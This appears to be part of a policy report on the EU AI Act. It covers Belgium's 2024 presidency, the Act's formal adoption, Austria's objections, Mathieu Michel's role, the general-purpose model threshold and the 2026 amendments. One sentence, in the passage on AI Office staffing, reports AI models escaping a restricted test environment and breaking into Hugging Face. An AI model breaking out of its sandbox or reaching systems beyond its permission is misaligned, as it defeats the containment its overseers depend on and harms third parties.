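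This vote did not mean that Belgium had turned against rules it had helped to write. As chair in early 2024, it had to find a text that 27 governments and the Parliament could accept, and its note to the ambassadors does not show what Belgium itself wanted on copyright. In 2025 it was speaking only for itself. Its objection was also consistent with the Act's design, because the law leaves so much of the detail on copyright to the code that protection will be weak if the code is. France, by contrast, had pressed for more room to keep training data confidential.

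The Commission has been much slower on the threshold. In the document that Bertuzzi and Comte obtained, dated 20 January 2025, France asked for an update by 2 August of that year. Germany also supported a higher figure, and the Commission planned to brief governments in September (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The August deadline passed without a change. In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later the Commission still had not committed to an update (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold appears to have remained at 10^25 into December 2026.

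Many more models now exceed the threshold. Bertuzzi expected tens of them to do so within months. In May 2026 Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put the number above 30, citing a count by the research group Epoch AI, but the site rated the evidence as weak. Whatever the exact number, a threshold meant for the few most advanced models now covers a good part of the industry, as France had warned. The duty to update the threshold "when necessary" has so far given France very little.

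Fines became possible on 2 August 2026, as scheduled in the presidency's timetable. The amending law of 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change this date. Besides imposing fines, the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Providers still have no harmonised standard that would give them a presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission had not even requested one for GPAI models, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

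The AI Office's AI safety unit has only about 40 staff, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The same reporting identified a gap that goes back to the 2024 text. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was unclear whether the Act covered this, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The January text excluded models used only for research and development from the definition of a GPAI model, but it also required providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks arising from "development", a word missing from Spain's November draft. The negotiators never explained how the two provisions fit together.

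## Formal adoption and Mathieu Michel's role

The ambassadors' vote on 2 February settled the content of the AI Act, but the Parliament and the ministers still had to pass it. The lawyer-linguists also had to turn the negotiators' draft into a clean legal text.

The European Parliament's committees on civil liberties and the internal market, which shared the file, voted jointly on the deal on 13 February. They approved it by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*. The full Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, which means about 85% of those taking part voted in favour.

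### Revising a text after the vote on it

In March, MEPs voted on a version that EU legal experts had neither translated nor validated, according to Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of 'AI Act' approved by MEPs* (2024). This let the Parliament vote about four weeks before the provisional date of 10–11 April. MEPs then received the legal revision as a corrigendum, a document that corrects an adopted text.

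Rule 241 of the European Parliament's rules (European Parliament, 2023) sets out how Parliament approves corrections. Its president first seeks the agreement of the other institutions, and the committee responsible then checks the corrections. Once announced in plenary, they count as approved unless a political group or a minimum number of members asks for a vote within 24 hours.

The Parliament published the corrigendum on 16 April. It corrected the law's language, numbering and cross-references, according to *EU*, a notice from the regulatory research service DataGuidance. The corrigendum gave the articles on general-purpose AI models their final numbers.

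Rule 241 covers the correction of errors, and renumbering an entire law stretches the meaning of "error". But no member objected when the text came to the plenary on 24 April, so the Parliament approved the final wording without a vote. Waiting for the lawyer-linguists would have left only the April sessions for the main vote.

### Why ministers passed the law without debating it

Coreper looked at the Act again in May. The Council of the EU's *'I/A' Item Note* (2024), a short paper the Council's secretariat prepared for the ambassadors, gave as its only reason for approval that the Parliament's vote reflected the compromise between the institutions and "should, therefore, be acceptable to the Council". The ambassadors were checking that the Parliament had voted for the agreed compromise, and they had no reason to reassess the law itself.

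They approved it on 15 May, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2024). The secretariat's paper of 14 May referred to one statement for the minutes, but the revised version a day later, the Council of the EU's *Note point "I/A"* (2024), referred to several. At least one government had apparently decided at the last moment to put its view on record.

Telecommunications ministers met in Brussels on 21 May. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2024) list the AI Act as the first of five legislative A items, which ministers adopt without discussion because Coreper has already agreed to them. The other four were energy laws.

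When ministers adopted the AI Act, which the presidency described that day as historic, they could only accept or reject the text. The Council had promised in February to accept the agreed text, and any change would have undone the first-reading deal just before the elections. Governments had influenced the law earlier, when they approved the negotiating mandate and when they decided whether to support the finished compromise.

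The Council is legally a single institution, whichever ministers attend. Telecoms ministers could therefore adopt energy laws. Two years later, the employment and social affairs ministers adopted the law that amended the AI Act (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). A items save ministers from repeating work their ambassadors have finished.

The drawback of passing a law as an A item is that the public doesn't hear ministers debate it before they adopt it. The minutes class the legislative A items as a "public deliberation", although ministers did not debate them. That day, ministers debated how to apply the EU's recent digital laws consistently, according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 21 May 2024* (2024). They also approved conclusions on future digital policy and cybersecurity.

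The minutes record no votes against the AI Act. They do record Hungary's votes against the electricity market directive and against both the regulation and the directive on gas and hydrogen, so the lack of a similar entry for the AI Act is good evidence that no government opposed it. Agence Europe's *EU Council officially adopts AI Act* (2024) reported that the 27 ministers approved it unanimously.

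### Austria's objections

Two governments attached statements to the minutes. France repeated the Commission's February commitments on how to apply the law. Austria set out eight objections, the fullest criticism of the Act that any member state put on record that day.

Austria questioned the decision to regulate policing through a law about products and markets. In its view, the need for AI and the risks of using it are very different for police than for companies. It also considered the exceptions for live facial recognition and other real-time biometric identification in public places too broad, even with the safeguards negotiators had added.

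It also wanted the Act to ban three uses that the law mostly treats as high-risk:

- police use of biometric identification on recorded material
- emotion recognition
- biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their physical or behavioural traits.

The Act bans some forms of the last two, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, but Austria wanted broader bans.

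Austria's data protection objections concerned the sandboxes for testing new AI systems. The Act exempts participants from fines, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains no such exemption. Austria argued that the exemption conflicted with the GDPR and with the independence of the authorities that enforce it. It also objected to a provision that lets developers in a sandbox reuse personal data collected for another purpose. Austria said the provision was too vague to serve as a legal basis and ignored the principle that organisations should process no more data than they need.

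Austria's last objection was about consumers. The Commission can add new uses to the list of high-risk systems only within the eight areas already on that list. Austria warned that the Commission could not add connected products or virtual assistants if they turned out to be dangerous.

Austria's objections did not change the law, and Austria did not vote against it. Member states may pass stricter national laws on biometric identification, so Austria could still limit its own police. But it could not narrow the sandbox rules for the whole EU or widen the Commission's power to extend the high-risk list.

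The presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed the Act on 13 June, four days after the European elections. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August, according to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which later amended the Act. By then, Belgium had handed the presidency to Hungary.

### What Mathieu Michel did

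Mathieu Michel was Belgium's Secretary of State for digitisation, administrative simplification, privacy protection and public buildings. He shared the chair of the telecoms ministers with Deputy Prime Minister Petra De Sutter, who was responsible for telecommunications and public administration.

De Sutter and Michel divided the work at a presidency conference in Ghent, according to *The Future of digital policy in Belgium and the European Union*, by the consultancy Political Intelligence. De Sutter concentrated on digital inclusion and green IT, and Michel on virtual identity, online responsibility and the transparency of algorithms. They disagreed about regulation. De Sutter, a Green, wanted the EU to tie all its future digital targets to environmental ones. Michel, a liberal, complained of overregulation and said that companies needed time to adapt to existing rules.

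He had made a similar argument before the presidency began, while the Parliament and the member states still disagreed over foundation models. In an interview with Science|Business, a news service on research policy, he warned that going too far in the AI Act could slow down start-ups and industry. He said Belgium's message as chair would be that "we need more governance, and not always focusing on regulation".

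Michel himself proposed a European Algorithms Agency, a centre of expertise rather than a regulator, whose staff could warn that a particular use of AI looked risky. He suggested that the law might require companies to consult it about high-risk uses, and he wanted it to work with large technology firms because they "have the power of innovation". The AI Act created nothing quite like it. The AI Office and its scientific panel deal mainly with general-purpose AI models, whereas Michel's agency would have advised on uses.

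Michel's worry about burdening start-ups resembled the argument France, Germany and Italy had made in November 2023. Yet the presidency in which he served refused to reopen the binding rules those governments disliked. A presidency has to defend the agreement it inherits, so the refusal is weak evidence of what he thought of the rules.

On 22 January 2024, the day after governments received the full text, Michel appeared before the Parliament's industry committee. According to the European Parliament's *Belgium Presidency debriefs EP committees on priorities*, he presented four priorities: the EU's digital identity framework, the digital skills gap, AI legislation and blockchain. De Sutter covered telecoms networks at the same meeting. The next day Michel spoke to the civil liberties committee about improving GDPR enforcement. Members heard that the vote on the AI Act would be in the first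 week of February. The Parliament attributed this answer only to "the Presidency", so it could have come from Michel or from Justice Minister Paul Van Tigchelt, who also addressed the committee.

Michel was most visible after the ministers' vote in May. In the Council's press release, reproduced in ERTICO's *Council gives final green light to the first worldwide rules on AI*, he said that the Act emphasised trust, transparency and accountability while allowing the technology to "flourish and boost European innovation". In Belga News Agency's *EU's AI Act gets green light*, he described the law as a balance between encouraging AI and respecting citizens' fundamental rights. He shared the announcement with De Sutter. On the Council's page about the meeting, she called the adoption historic, while Michel spoke more generally about completing Europe's digital transformation.

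The clearest claim about Michel's role is in a Belga report, carried in translation by European Newsroom, which said he had to steer the approval procedure on behalf of the presidency. That fits his office, but other people did most of the documented work. Officials chaired the technical meetings and completed the text in January. The presidency defended the compromise in a note to Coreper, and the ambassadors' deputies took the decision on 2 February.

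Published accounts of the bargaining that month name Volker Wissing in Berlin and Alessio Butti in Rome but usually refer to the Belgian side simply as the presidency. They do not establish whether Michel chose the take-it-or-leave-it approach, or whether he called Wissing or the French ministers to win their support. He may well have done so, since this is ordinary work for the politician in charge of a file and is not recorded in minutes, but it would be a guess to credit him personally with persuading Germany or France.

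Michel's later reflections on the Act are hard to find. He discussed it on the Innovantage Podcast in an episode about regulation, online anonymity and trust. According to the programme's description, he explains why the Act "took five years" and how regulation can help technology advance. He is introduced there mainly as an advocate of digital identity, the first of the priorities he had presented to the Parliament. By July 2025, when Belgium voted against the code of practice for GPAI models, Vanessa Matz was responsible for digital policy.

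### The citizens' panel

The presidency also consulted the public on AI. It brought together 60 randomly selected Belgians over three weekends between February and April 2024, and they produced a report with nine key messages. The presidency's *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* presented the panel as the first project of its kind under a presidency.

The participants saw two gaps between their concerns and the AI Act. They thought the EU was overlooking the energy, materials and water that AI consumes. They also regarded deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video of people or events) as a serious threat to democracy, and were surprised that the Act treated them as low-risk.

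The complaint about deepfakes was accurate, since the Act required little more than clear labels. But the presidency overstated its case by writing in the same press release that the Act "makes no mention" of AI's environmental impact. Article 1 refers to environmental protection, which the Council had conceded to the Parliament, although a general reference is much weaker than a limit on energy use.

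The panel could not change the Act, because the ambassadors had settled the text before the participants finished their work. The presidency intended the panel's report for the EU's agenda after the elections. *The Belgian presidency of the Council of the EU concludes*, an account of the presidency's achievements from the office of Belgian Foreign Minister Hadja Lahbib, mentions the panel but does not name the AI Act. It counts 74 laws on which Belgium reached a deal in trilogue. The AI Act could not be among them, because Spain had chaired its last trilogue.

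### The Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act has been amended since ministers adopted it in 2024. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026, ministers approved it on 29 June, and the two institutions signed it on 8 July.

Most importantly, it postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were about to start applying. The European Parliament and Council of the EU explained in the recitals that the technical standards companies needed were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for checking whether systems complied. Without the delay, companies would have had to meet the requirements before these were ready. The Council's press release on the amendments gives the new dates.

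| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products, such as lifts or toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for providers with a grace period | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

Under the omnibus, companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the 2024 text required them to ensure a sufficient level of it. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, for which the Commission can set AI requirements under separate legislation. From December 2026, the Act also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as systems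 that can foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that Brussels had only gained time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and most of those requirements remain. But the 16-month delay has real effects on a company that would have had to comply in August 2026, or on a job applicant whom a hiring tool rejects in the meantime.

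Belgium supported the amendments and explained its position in a statement for the minutes, printed in the Council of the EU's *'I/A' Item Note* (2026). It said the text balanced simplification with fundamental rights, and it called the ban on non-consensual sexual deepfakes a prerequisite for its support.

It also expressed two regrets. The first was the delay in marking AI-generated content. Belgium accepted that there were technical difficulties but thought postponing protection against deepfakes carried considerable risk, a concern the citizens' panel had raised two years earlier. The second concerned a provision that allows more companies to process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, but only where "strictly necessary" to find and correct bias in AI systems. Belgium wanted the law to define that condition more clearly and to do more to encourage alternatives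 such as synthetic data, which can reduce the need for real people's records.
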